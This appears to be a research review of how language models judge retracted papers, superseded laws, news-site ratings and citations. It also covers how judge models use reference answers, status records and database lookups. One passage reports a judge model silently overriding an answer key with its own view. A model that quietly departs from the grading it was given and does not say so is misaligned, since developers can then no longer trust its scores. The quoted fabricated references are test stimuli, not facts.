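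In a second experiment, researchers took 61 claims from retracted articles and asked the model ten times whether each was true. About two-thirds of the answers were at least partly positive, and only 1% called the claim false. One claim was that *Acinonyx kurteni* is the earliest known species of cheetah. The species was based on a single forged fossil, and the article was retracted in 2012. A claim from a retracted article can still be true, so some of the positive answers may have been right.

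Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open-weight models without web access the titles and abstracts of 161 articles, all retracted at least nine months before the models' cutoffs. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B identified 18% as retracted, Google's Gemma 3 identified 16% and a DeepSeek R1 model identified 12%. The models' explanations were often wrong even when their verdicts were right.

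The models very rarely classed an article as retracted when it wasn't. Thelwall also tested them on 34,070 articles from eight journals, almost none of them retracted. Given only titles and abstracts, the models wrongly classed an article as retracted in 28 of about 48,800 definite answers, or 0.06%.

Taken together, the models labeled 15% of the retracted articles as retracted, more than 250 times their false-alarm rate, so a "retracted" verdict is strong evidence of a retraction. But they labeled 85% of the retracted articles and nearly 100% of the sound ones "not retracted," which means that this verdict lowers the odds of a retraction by only about 15%. If 2% of the papers on a list had been retracted, so would about 1.7% of those the models labeled "not retracted."

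The prompt may have made the models look worse than they are. It told them to answer from the title and abstract, and they often replied that the text gave no sign of a retraction. They might have done better if asked what they remembered about the article.

The false-alarm rate also depends on whose papers are being checked. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test of 21 chatbots by Konradin Metze and colleagues. They used 50 retracted and 50 sound papers by Joachim Boldt, the researcher with the most retractions on Retraction Watch's leaderboard, and 32 papers by other people named J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They wrongly flagged as retracted almost 18% of Joachim Boldt's sound papers and about 4.5% of the papers by the other J. Boldts.

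A flag on one of Boldt's papers multiplied the odds of a retraction by less than three. The chatbots seem to have relied partly on his reputation, much as they do with publishers. They may also have confused some of the other authors with him.

### Knowing the paper but missing the retraction

A model can remember a paper's findings in detail without connecting them to the paper's retraction. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots which studies had reached the conclusions of 93 retracted stem-cell papers. ChatGPT-4o based 74 of its answers on retracted papers and mentioned the retraction in about 47. Grok 3 based 69 on retracted papers and mentioned the retraction in 32. ChatGPT supplied links in some answers, so it may have been searching the web, which would make its stored knowledge look better than it was.

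DeepSeek-V3 used a retracted paper only once, but this was no sign of caution. It gave fabricated references in 82 of its 93 answers.

Training data may be part of the reason. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, searched peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers for training models, and found about 12,200 papers that had been retracted before December 2022. For 79% of the papers in a checked sample, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. Training on peS2o would expose a model to those papers' findings without any notice that they had been retracted.

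Later papers add to the problem by citing retracted work. In a separate random sample, Gracia found that 53% of retracted papers were cited a year or more after retraction.

Other training data, such as news reports, may well mention the retractions, especially of famous papers. Thelwall suggests that a model may have learned about a retraction but stored it in a way that prompting with the paper's title and abstract doesn't retrieve. Gracia's figures also depend on checks by an AI model, and Gracia co-founded a company that develops related tools.

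A closed-book model can only guess whether a paper has been retracted since its cutoff, though it might suspect one that critics had attacked earlier. In Thelwall and colleagues' set, 14 articles had a retraction, correction or first critical comment recorded after the cutoff, but six of these had in fact drawn public criticism before it. A later cutoff would solve only a small part of the problem, because the three open-weight models missed at least 82% of famous retractions that they had ample opportunity to learn about.

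Labenbacher and colleagues compared old and recent retractions using nine free AI tools, at least some of which could search. They asked five questions about each of 15 retracted papers, the ten most cited and five retracted around May 2025. The best tool, ChatGPT 5, answered all five questions correctly for eight papers. The researchers report that the tools handled old and recent retractions equally badly, though five recent papers are too few to detect anything but a very large difference.

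### Outdated law

Laws allow a clearer test because each version has an exact start date. A model can apply an old rule to new facts because it never learned of the amendment (staleness), or apply a new rule to old facts that the earlier version governs (a bias towards recent law). *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tested for both errors using questions about German statutes. Legal experts had checked the questions.

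The staleness test has 115 questions whose answers depend on amendments made after 1 November 2024, including the change in the rules for tenants. Without search, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right conclusion on 40% and Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 24%. Neither gave fully correct reasoning for any question. Many of the questions have only two possible answers, so guessing would be right about half the time. ChatGPT scored below that, which suggests that it often applied the old rule, since the questions were designed so that the old rule gives the wrong answer.

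The researchers instructed the models to rely only on the legal texts provided and to refuse if those were insufficient. In this condition the researchers provided no texts, so refusing was always the correct response. Sonnet refused 22 times and ChatGPT never did.

To test for a bias towards recent law, Prior and colleagues used questions about events that predate an amendment. In one, a police officer orders a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver in March 2017 without asking the judge on duty. That was unlawful until an amendment in August 2017. Without search, three newer models reached the right conclusion on 35% to 50% of the 113 questions of this type.

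The researchers then compared cases from before and after October 2014. Without search, the models did about equally well on both, and the researchers call their evidence for a recency bias mixed. But this comparison can't rule out the bias. Every question requires a superseded version of the law, so a model that always applied current law would do badly on both.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, found much stronger evidence in Chinese civil judgments. China's Civil Code replaced several older laws in 2021, but the older laws still govern many disputes about earlier events. The researchers gave nine models the facts and claims from sampled cases and asked which provisions applied. They scored each answer as

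score = correct provisions in the correct version / all provisions chosen by the model or cited by the court

All nine models scored above 0.70 when the new code applied and below 0.25 when the older laws did. Between 69% and 94% of each model's errors came from using the new code in place of an older law.

When asked about the laws themselves, the models correctly identified whether a provision came from the old or new law 88% to 100% of the time, and they correctly answered more than 80% of questions about the rules for choosing between the two. A brief hint about these rules raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on old-law cases from about 0.14 to 0.5, but it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score only from about 0.02 to 0.1.

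A possible explanation for both studies' results is that the model applies its stored version as if it were current, regardless of when the events happened. This would cause errors for events after the latest amendment, which the stored version lacks, and for events before an earlier amendment, which it already includes.

Gracia's questions about corrected EU laws suggest that models often don't know which version is current. Five models each answered 59 questions without documents. Of the answers that matched one version, 45% matched the uncorrected one. A model said it didn't know in only one of the 295 answers. When shown both versions without dates, the models chose the corrected one 53% of the time, barely above chance.

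### How quickly a stored rating goes out of date

Expert ratings of news sites change slowly. NewsGuard scores sites from 0 to 100, and researchers commonly treat 60 as the threshold for trustworthiness. *Best practices for source-based research on misinformation and news trustworthiness using NewsGuard* (Lühring, Metzler and colleagues, 2025) found that its ratings had been relatively stable since 2022. According to a summary of that study, NewsGuard reviewed a site every 249 days on average, but the score changed about every 570 days. The researchers' conference slides, *Best Practices for Source-Based Research on News Trustworthiness* (2025), give an average of two years.

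A site's rating can change even when the site hasn't. Nieman Lab reports that NewsGuard reversed its rating of the *Daily Mail* website after a second review, admitting it had made a mistake. NewsGuard's founders also say more than 500 sites have improved in line with its criteria, so an outdated rating can be too low as well as too high.

These figures count any change in score, and many changes are probably too small to move a site across the boundary. If a site's score changes every two years, and we assume that one change in ten crosses the boundary, about 5% of sites change class each year.

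If q is the share of sites that change class each year and t is the age of the model's information in years, the share of verdicts that are out of date is

share out of date = 1 − (1 − q)^t

This ignores sites that change class and then change back. For a model 18 months past its cutoff, t is 1.5.

| Sites that change class each year | Out-of-date verdicts per 1,000 sites |
|---|---|
| 2% | 30 |
| 5% | 74 |
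| 10% | 146 |

The true number is probably somewhat higher, because a model has less information about the period just before its cutoff. If its information about news sites is eight months older than the cutoff suggests, the middle figure rises from 74 to about 105.

Staleness is still a smaller problem than the model's original errors. Suppose the model classified 80% of sites correctly at its cutoff and 7.4% of sites have changed class since. Its accuracy is now about 0.8 × 0.926 + 0.2 × 0.074, or 76%. The second term covers sites the model had misclassified that have since moved into the class it gave them.

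An average over sites also hides how large an effect one popular site can have. Lühring and colleagues repeated an earlier analysis of the links that politicians shared on Twitter, using NewsGuard ratings from different years. With the 2024 ratings, the share of untrustworthy links from politicians in the German party AfD roughly doubled, almost entirely because the tabloid site bild.de had gone from trustworthy to untrustworthy. A model with the old rating would misjudge a large share of the links people shared, even though it was wrong about only one site.

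## Can a model judge whether a text is well sourced without opening the sources?

A judge model often grades a whole text instead of a single reference. A developer might ask it to score a research report with sixty footnotes from 1 to 5 on how verifiable the claims are or how relevant the sources are. Developers use such scores to compare AI research tools and choose between drafts. A judge that sees only the report can tell which claims have a reference and how plausible each reference looks. Unless it remembers the source, it can't tell whether a link works or what the page contains.

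### Three judges and 108 clinical texts

Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues (2026), in *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*, tested such judges on advice about rare neuromuscular diseases. They wrote 36 clinical scenarios about three pairs of diseases that doctors can easily confuse, such as Duchenne and Becker muscular dystrophy. Three systems answered every scenario, which made 108 texts. All three used GPT-4.1 but gave it different evidence:

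- The plain system gave it only the scenario.
- The document system added passages from clinical reference works and from abstracts in PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers.
- The graph system added facts from a database that the researchers had built, in which facts carry the PubMed identifiers of the papers they came from.

The graph system's texts cited PubMed identifiers about 30 times each on average. The other two systems' texts contained none.

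Three judges, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3 Haiku, scored each text for verifiability and four other qualities without being told which system wrote it. In a second round, they also received an audit that listed the identifiers in the text and showed which ones led to real papers in the right field. The table shows the average verifiability scores.

| Judge | Plain, blind | Document, blind | Graph, blind | Plain, audited | Document, audited | Graph, audited |
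|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 4.50 | 4.81 | 4.78 | 1.14 | 1.22 | 4.70 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.53 | 3.95 | 4.16 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 4.39 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.00 | 5.00 | 4.83 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.86 |
| All three | 4.34 | 4.58 | 4.59 | 1.38 | 1.43 | 4.65 |

Without the audit, the judges hardly distinguished the systems. With it, the scores of the plain and document systems fell by about three points.

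### What the agreement figure means

Agreement between the judges rose from −0.09 to 0.89. These figures are values of Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the judges' disagreement with what chance would produce:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 if the judges always agree, about 0 if their scores for the same text differ as much as scores picked at random from the whole pool, and negative if they differ more. One common version measures disagreement as the squared difference between two scores.

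If two judges give every text a 5 and a third gives every text a 4, the squared differences between pairs of judges are 0, 1 and 1, which average 0.67. Two scores picked at random from the whole pool have an average squared difference of 0.44, so alpha is 1 − 0.67/0.44, or about −0.5. If an audit then leads the judges to give a third of the texts 5, 5 and 4, and the rest 1, 1 and 2, the average squared difference between judges is still 0.67. The average for scores picked at random rises to about 5.4, because the pool now contains both high and low scores, and alpha rises to about 0.88.

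The judges' scores in this example differ by just as much in both rounds. In the table, Claude 3 Haiku gave nearly everything a 5, DeepSeek-V3 scored about a point lower, and neither varied its scores much between systems. This may be a simpler explanation for the −0.09 than a fundamental disagreement about what "verifiable" means, which is how Ahmed and colleagues interpret it.

### Did the judges score how well referenced a text looked?

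The blind judges in Ahmed and colleagues' study had no means of checking references, so the researchers are right that the scores don't measure whether the references hold up. They also conclude that the scores measure how referenced a text looks, but that doesn't fit the results very well. A text with 30 identifiers looks very different from one with none, and the judges were told to give a 1 if there were no citations. Yet Claude 3 Haiku gave every text from the plain system a 5, and only DeepSeek-V3 scored the graph system noticeably higher than the plain one, by 0.63 points.

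The judges may instead have rewarded advice that sounded like standard medicine, which a doctor could presumably look up. Their blind scores for the other four qualities were also mostly above 4, so they may have given a text they liked good marks for everything.

The paper also states that judges rate fabricated citations as valid, but this experiment can't show that. None of the 108 texts contained invented PubMed identifiers, because the graph system gave only real ones and the other systems gave none. Replacing the real identifiers with invented ones, and leaving the rest of the text unchanged, would have tested the claim.

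The second round is weaker evidence than the jump in scores suggests, because the prompt included instructions that nearly determined the scores. Judges were to give a low score (1–2) if the audit showed no identifiers or mostly ones from the wrong field, and a high score (4–5) if most were real and relevant. The average scores all fall within those ranges, apart from rounding. Ahmed and colleagues write that only the audit was new, but these instructions were new too. A program that counted identifiers could have separated the graph system from the others almost perfectly without consulting PubMed.

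The second round does show that even cheap, older models can apply an audit when told how. They would probably apply a faulty audit too. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) found in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* that judges with an incomplete record missed outdated citations that they had caught when they had only the texts.

All three judges were also older models, which the researchers chose partly for their speed and low cost. *Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, by planting one fault in a research report, such as a missing piece of evidence, and checking whether the judge scored the original higher. The best judge, GPT-5.3-Codex, did so 47.5% of the time. Ties counted as failures, so it didn't necessarily score the faulty report higher in the other cases. Having GPT-5.4 score short passages instead of the whole report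 raised its rate from 38% to 55%.

Newer judges can therefore miss faults too, though the test was not specifically about references and stronger models have since come out. A current frontier model would probably notice that a text contains no identifiers, because that takes only careful reading. But it would have to rely on its patchy memory of papers to judge whether identifiers are genuine if it couldn't look them up.

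### What the clinicians saw

Three neurologists also scored texts from the plain and graph systems without knowing which system had written them. All three rated the graph system's texts as more verifiable, by 1.65, 0.67 and 1.30 points. The smallest difference came from a trainee, who marked the graph system down for citing facts that specialists know from memory.

This shows that a reader could tell the texts apart without an audit, but the clinicians, unlike the blind judges, were asked to pick one claim from each text and try to verify it on PubMed. They may have scored the graph system higher because its claims checked out, or simply because they could see the identifiers.

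The paper reports that the audited judges' verifiability scores had a correlation of 0.73 with the two senior neurologists' scores, 46 in all, but only 0.25 with those of one senior neurologist and the trainee, on 72 texts. Ahmed and colleagues take the 0.73 correlation as support for using judges to screen texts for verifiability.

Much of the difference probably comes from which clinicians scored the texts. The audited judges scored nearly every text close to one end of the scale, so the correlation mostly reflects how sharply the clinicians separated the two systems. The trainee separated them least. The higher figure also seems to include 11 texts twice, because both senior neurologists scored them.

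On the 72 texts, the correlation with the clinicians was 0.30 for the blind judges and 0.25 for the audited judges. The audit increased the judges' agreement with each other but not with the clinicians. The 0.73 is therefore a poor basis for replacing clinicians with judges, even audited ones.

### Fake references and wrong answers

Earlier research gives better evidence that references influence judges. Chen and colleagues compared human and model judges in 2024. According to *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), they found vulnerabilities to authority cues. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) adapted their method, adding quotations from famous people and references to books and websites. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) cites the study by Chen and colleagues as part of the evidence that appeals to authority raise judges' scores even when the prompt warns against them.

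*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) tested newer judges on 500 pairs of answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. Another model added invented references and scholarly language to the wrong answer in each pair. One wrong answer claimed that "Sokolov et al." had documented in 2021 that phones die if charged past 100%. The judge had to pick the correct answer, so guessing would score 50%.

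The correct answers were also reworded to sound casual or unsure, which could have made the judges less likely to favor them. A second test helps rule this out because it paired hesitant correct answers with assertive wrong ones that had no references.

| Judge | Correct, fake references | Correct, fake references and a warning | Correct, assertive wording only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 99.0% |
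| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 92.8% |

Confident wording alone rarely misled the judges, so the references and scholarly language probably caused most of the errors in the first test. Warning the judges that fake citations don't make an answer more correct helped all three but didn't solve the problem.

Some of the errors are debatable. One question is what link Andrew Wakefield's *Lancet* paper on autism "confirmed". The supposedly wrong answer is that the paper documented a link with vaccination, which the paper, since retracted, had claimed. A judge could reasonably prefer it as the more direct answer to a badly worded question.

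References can also affect models that aren't choosing between answers. Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, tested seven models on a benchmark of 220,564 prompts and found that adding a citation, real or fabricated, increased hallucinations. The increase was largest, at 3 to 22 percentage points, when a fabricated citation accompanied a true claim. Simple deference can't explain this, because a model that deferred to the citation would accept the true claim.

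These findings are compatible with the small differences between blind scores in the clinical experiment. The plain texts already averaged 4.34 out of 5, which left the graph system's references little room to raise the score, whereas a forced choice between two answers can show a preference even when both would score highly.

### Relevance from a title or an identifier

A judge can compare a reference's title with the claim it is meant to support, but the writer supplied that title. A model that invents a reference will normally give it a suitable title, so a fabricated reference may look more relevant than a real one. For example, if an invented paper on night shifts and medication errors had an identifier that led to a study of kidney stones, a judge reading only the report would still call the reference relevant. A bare identifier is even less useful, unless the judge remembers which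 paper it belongs to.

In a separate test on the same 36 scenarios, Ahmed and colleagues told three models to cite a PubMed identifier for every clinical claim, then looked up all the identifiers to measure how often they led to the wrong paper.

| Model | Identifiers | Relevant field | Unrelated field | Not in PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 577 | 15.3% | 78.9% | 5.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 415 | 11.8% | 79.8% | 8.4% |
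| DeepSeek-V3 | 163 | 10.4% | 82.8% | 6.7% |

PubMed numbers its records roughly in sequence, so an invented number of the right length usually belongs to some real paper. A check that tested only whether an identifier exists would pass 94% of those from Claude Opus 4.6, but just 15% led to papers on neuromuscular disease.

The researchers classified papers by searching for keywords, mainly in their titles, so these percentages are rough. A useful paper on immune therapy could count as unrelated if its title contained none of the keywords. A paper can also be in the right field without supporting the claim it is cited for. The graph system's identifiers all led to papers in the right field, but the text cited one of them, a paper on myasthenia gravis of the eye, for the prognosis of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a different disease.

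### Relevant pages that don't support the claim

The audit behind the graph system's score of 4.65 covered only the existence and field of its sources, not whether they supported its claims. Ahmed and colleagues checked support separately by having GPT-4.1 compare 200 of the system's claims with the abstracts of the papers cited for them. The abstract directly supported the claim in 53% of cases, contradicted it in 1%, and did neither in 46%. The paper's summary calls this "99% claim-support agreement", which counts every claim that the abstract didn't contradict. The true rate of support is probably between 53% and 99%, because abstracts leave out much of what a paper contains.

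Web citations have the same weakness. Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models and found that most links worked and most pages were on the right subject, but a model's relevance score was a poor guide to its support score. GPT-5.4 had the second-highest relevance score, 93.7%, but came tenth for support. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored slightly lower on relevance, at 91.1%, and came second for support, at 68.9%.

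Longer searches widened the gap between citations' relevance and their support for the claims. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of citations that supported their claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Relevance stayed above 92% for both. A judge that saw only the finished reports would have found the references on topic and might have preferred the reports based on more searching.

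The scoring was strict, so the support figures are probably too low. A citation failed if the verdict was uncertain or the judge couldn't find the fact on the page. The method also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including some that the writer may not have meant to source. Models did the grading, though the researchers calibrated the support check by reviewing 50 to 100 verdicts by hand.

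Even a report whose sources support every claim can be out of date. *DREAM* (Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 20 questions whose answers change quickly, such as the legal status of TikTok in the US. One set of reports used information from December 2025, and another simulated a knowledge cutoff of January 2025. A judge without search gave the current reports an average of 50.02 for comprehensiveness and the outdated ones 50.04.

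## Does giving the model records, references or search tools solve the problem?

A judge that can't tell a current report from an outdated one lacks information. A developer can supply it by giving the model the correct answer, a record of which documents are still in force, or a search tool. All of these can help a good deal, but a model may use its stored knowledge instead of the information it receives, or rely on a record so heavily that it treats a gap in the record as a fact.

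### Grading against a supplied answer

Developers often use a judge model to grade factual answers against a reference answer. The prompt contains the question, the reference and the answer to grade. The judge only has to check whether the two answers agree, so in principle it needs no knowledge of the subject.

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges grade this way. They replaced correct references with wrong ones and had thirteen judges grade two answers to each question, one matching the original reference and one matching the replacement. For a question about the number of University of California campuses, the correct reference is 10 and the replacement is 126, so a judge that follows the replacement should accept "126" and reject "10".

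The table shows results for SciQ, a set of science questions. Random replacements were answers to other questions, while plausible ones were wrong answers that could pass for correct.

| Judge | Accuracy with correct reference | Accuracy with random replacement | Drop, random (points) | Drop, plausible (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 59.8 | 13.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 57.6 | 15.7 |
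| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 49.3 | 19.1 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| Qwen-3-30B-think | 99.0% | 85.2% | 13.8 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 2.3 | 1.3 |

GPT-4o and Llama failed in different ways. With random replacements, GPT-4o rejected nearly everything. It accepted the answer that matched the reference only 14% of the time and also rejected most of the original answers. Llama accepted the original answer 58% of the time even though that answer contradicted the reference, which suggests that it often graded from its own knowledge.

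Lee and colleagues ran a control that helps to explain the drops. They first asked each judge the questions directly. Where its answer differed from the correct reference, they used that answer as the replacement. The drop almost disappeared, so the judges could evidently perform the task when the replacement matched their own answers. The researchers conclude that judges rely on stored knowledge over the reference when the two conflict.

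This is probably right for strong conflicts, but the control suggests that a conflict alone isn't enough. On these questions the correct reference contradicted the judge's own answer, yet the judge graded about as accurately with it as when its own answer was the reference. Judges may follow a reference when it is plausible and they are less sure of their own answer. Consistent with this, accuracy dropped more when the replacement was a famous person, such as Dwayne Johnson as the star of *The Elephant Man*, than when it was an obscure one. It also dropped less for facts that change quickly than for facts that never change, which is encouraging because stored knowledge of quickly changing facts is the most likely to be out of date.

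### Does a more capable judge follow the reference?

Lee and colleagues say that the problem persists as model capacity increases. This holds for parameter count in some of the older models. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the drop on SciQ with random replacements was 42 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 58 points for the 72-billion-parameter model.

The claim doesn't fit GPT-5, whose largest drop across four question sets and both kinds of replacement was 2.8 points. It also doesn't fit Qwen-3-30B-think, which was trained to reason before answering and lost 14 points, compared with 49 for the ordinary version. A reasoning model with 4 billion parameters lost 40 points, so size may help once a model has learned to reason. More parameters alone didn't solve the problem, but some more capable models had largely overcome it by 2025.

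Prompting was a poor substitute. Telling GPT-4o to use only the reference reduced its drop on SciQ from 48.7 points to 34.1. Asking it to write out its reasoning increased the drop to 66.2, although it helped when the replacements were plausible.

Whether ignoring an absurd reference is a fault depends on the judge's job. In one example, the question is who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, and the replacement reference is "Bing Russell". GPT-4o wrote that the reference was wrong and the answer should be Shere Khan, so it marked "Bing Russell" incorrect. Lee and colleagues count this as a failure because the judge's job was to grade by the reference. A developer comparing several systems would agree, since the scores are of little use if the judge corrects the answer key without saying so. But someone who gives a colleague an answer key with an absurd entry would want to be told,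 and the experiment gave judges no credit for reporting a bad reference.

The results for plausible replacements are more relevant to citation checking, because errors in real records usually look plausible. These drops were much smaller but still substantial for GPT-4o. Following the reference can also cause errors, because answer keys go out of date and a judge that follows an outdated key will mark current answers wrong. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) found in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* that 76% of the annotation errors they identified in three question sets arose because the true answer had changed.

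### Records with missing entries

Models can also rely too heavily on a record. Shah and colleagues tested this with internet standards, which are numbered documents called RFCs. A public index lists which RFC replaced which. In 2008, for example, RFC 5321 replaced RFC 2821 as the standard for sending email, so an answer that cites RFC 2821 as the standard for a later date is outdated.

The researchers wrote 48 such outdated answers and gave them to four judges, along with the titles, dates and abstracts of the old and new documents. They removed any sentence in the abstracts that mentioned the replacement, so the judges usually had to infer it. They counted an error as caught only if the judge gave replacement as the reason. Some versions of the prompt also included a line from a record giving the old document's status.

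With a correct record, each judge caught 47 or 48 of the 48 errors. A simple program that looked up the status would have caught all of them, so this result is weak evidence of the judges' ability. Shah and colleagues then deleted half of the replacements from the record, which left 24 replaced documents listed as "in force". The table shows how many of the 24 errors each judge caught when the same line appeared in different forms.

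| Judge | Texts only | "In force" | "No replacement recorded" | Labelled as an unverified note | With a warning that the record is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with no record. When they missed an error, they nearly always passed the answer without comment. All four again caught fewer errors when the researchers deleted a different random half of the documents, though the two deleted halves shared 12 documents.

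Gemini even missed an error when the newer document's title, "Reclassification of RFC 1142 to Historic", clearly indicated that the old one was obsolete. It probably also failed to use some of its stored knowledge, because in a pilot with a partly different set of documents, it had correctly identified 11 of 24 citations as replaced from the citation alone.

"No replacement recorded" is true of the incomplete record, but it helped very little. A record that contains nothing false can still mislead a judge by leaving something out.

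Trusting the record was reasonable, since nothing in the prompt suggested that it had gaps. Gemini followed a status line that conflicted with its own reading, whereas GPT-4o overruled explicit references in the other experiment. This difference could come from the models or the tasks. Most people know who Mowgli's enemy is, while the judges here had to infer a replacement by comparing two abstracts. A model may follow the supplied information more often when its own answer is less certain, though neither experiment tested this directly.

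### What a warning costs

Warning the judges that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost catches for Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude, but it also increased false alarms. Shah and colleagues measured false alarms with 48 correct answers citing older RFCs that newer ones had amended but not replaced. With the plain "in force" line, GPT-5.5 and Gemini raised no false alarms. With the warning, GPT-5.5 wrongly called 8 of these RFCs replaced and Gemini 6, the same numbers as when given only the texts. Claude's false alarms rose from 4 to 7.

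The researchers suggest that the judges went back to relying on the texts instead of weighing them against the record. They argue that a judge weighing both would have no reason to flag more of these amended documents, because their status lines were correct. But a judge can't tell a correct "in force" line from one that is wrong because the document's replacement is missing from the record. When the record is known to have gaps, a judge should trust all such lines less, which naturally leads to some extra false alarms. The researchers may still be right that the judges overreacted, because the false alarms of GPT-5.5 and Gemini returned all the way to the text-only level.

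The texts aren't a fully reliable alternative to the record either. When the old and new documents had nearly identical titles, Claude caught 30 of 33 replacements from the texts and Gemma caught 29. When the titles differed, Claude caught 7 of 15 and Gemma caught 2. The judges seem to have treated resemblance as evidence of replacement. That often works for internet standards but could fail badly for contracts, where an amendment may look nothing like the original.

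Another option is to let the judge report a conflict. When Shah and colleagues added this choice, Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 errors and almost never for correct answers. A person could then have checked those 14 cases. The other judges rarely used it, so offering the option may not be enough.

### Lookups that treat a missing paper as a fake

For references, a bibliographic database is the equivalent of a status record. Kim and colleagues let models query databases while judging the references in HALLMARK. They also tested bibtex-updater, both alone and as a tool for the models. This rule-based program compares each reference with database records.

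| Verifier | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 from memory | 83.7% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 96.7% | 47.8% |
| GPT-5.1 with bibtex-updater as a tool | 98.0% | 47.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with bibtex-updater as a tool | 99.0% | 43.1% |
| bibtex-updater alone | 82.0% | 5.1% |

With the tools, the models caught nearly every bad reference but also raised more false alarms. In tests from the same month, Sonnet's false-positive rate was 12.7% from memory and more than three times that with the tool. According to Kim and colleagues, the models tended to flag a reference as soon as one database returned no match.

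The researchers isolated this mistake by removing the language model. They searched the databases Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv for every title and applied different rules to the same results.

| Flag a reference if | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Value of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| any database lacks it | 83.5% | 72.9% | 1.1 |
| fewer than half of the databases have it | 41.7% | 20.1% | 2.1 |
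| all three databases lack it | 25.1% | 4.9% | 5.1 |

The last column is again the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate. Flagging a reference if even one database lacks it is almost useless, because each database covers only part of the literature. arXiv, for example, holds only papers submitted to it.

Flagging a reference only when all three databases lack its title avoids most false alarms but misses three-quarters of the bad references. Many of these have a real title with the wrong authors or venue, so a title search finds a match. A verifier also has to compare the other details, as bibtex-updater does. The retrieval system that helped GPT-5.6 Luna catch more bad citations without adding false alarms did this too.

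A failed search can look like a missing paper too. During the tests, Semantic Scholar, another database, rejected the researchers' access key. OpenAlex began to require a key in early 2026, so software written for the old system stopped working. A verifier that treats an error message as "no record found" will flag real citations as fabricated whenever a database is down.

Tools sometimes reduce false alarms. Giving GPT-5.1 access to bibtex-updater cut its false-positive rate from 28.5% to 4.5% and raised its detection rate from 84.6% to 97.5% on the references that ChatGPT wrote for the 2023 experiment. The genuine references in that set are journal articles that databases cover well, so the tool seldom returned an ambiguous result. The same setup had a false-positive rate of 47% on machine-learning papers, so a verifier's performance in one field is a poor guide to its performance in another.

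### A program first, then a model

Kim and colleagues got their best results by running bibtex-updater first and sending only the uncertain references to a language model. Of 1,119 references, the program settled 882 and passed 237 to Sonnet 4.6, which was allowed up to five tool calls per reference. Sonnet labelled 151 of the 237 as hallucinated and 2 as valid, and left 84 unresolved.

Counting the unresolved references as hallucinated gives a detection rate of 99.0% and a false-positive rate of 3.7%. But Kim and colleagues developed the program alongside the benchmark, so they treat these figures as an upper bound. On a second set of references, the detection rate was the same and the false-positive rate was 5.8%.

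Another reason for caution is that the 84 unresolved references were counted as fabricated. Leaving them out barely changes the false-positive rate, so nearly all of them must have been bad. That is plausible for HALLMARK, whose genuine references are mostly well-indexed conference papers. But in a history article that cites theses, archive reports and old books, many unresolved references would be genuine, and counting those as fabricated would repeat the mistake of flagging whatever a database lacks.

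Even with a 99.0% detection rate and a 3.7% false-positive rate, people would still have a lot of checking to do. In a batch of 10,000 citations, 200 of them bad, the system would flag 198 bad citations and about 363 genuine ones. About 35% of its flags would be correct, or 26% at the higher false-positive rate. That is much better than the 10% for Sonnet working from memory, but most of the flagged citations would still be genuine.

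### Did the models actually search?

*GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) seems to show that search doesn't help. The researchers gave thirteen models 50 valid and 50 invalid references from an audit of published papers and asked whether each was accurate. With online search enabled, the models averaged 38% accuracy, when guessing would have scored 50%. GPT-5 scored 36%. Only Baidu's ERNIE did better than guessing, scoring 56% by calling 94 of the 100 references invalid.

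The study provides little evidence that the models searched much. The researchers prompted the models for a verdict and a short reason but didn't tell them to look anything up. They turned search on through a third-party service and acknowledge that this may not have activated each developer's full search tools. They report the models' accuracy but not their number of searches.

Another of their experiments also suggests that the models did not search much. When the same models had to produce references, turning on search and step-by-step reasoning changed the share of invalid references by less than one percentage point for nine of the thirteen. Models that had looked up real papers should have improved much more. The 38% is therefore weak evidence about search and may mostly reflect judgements made without it.

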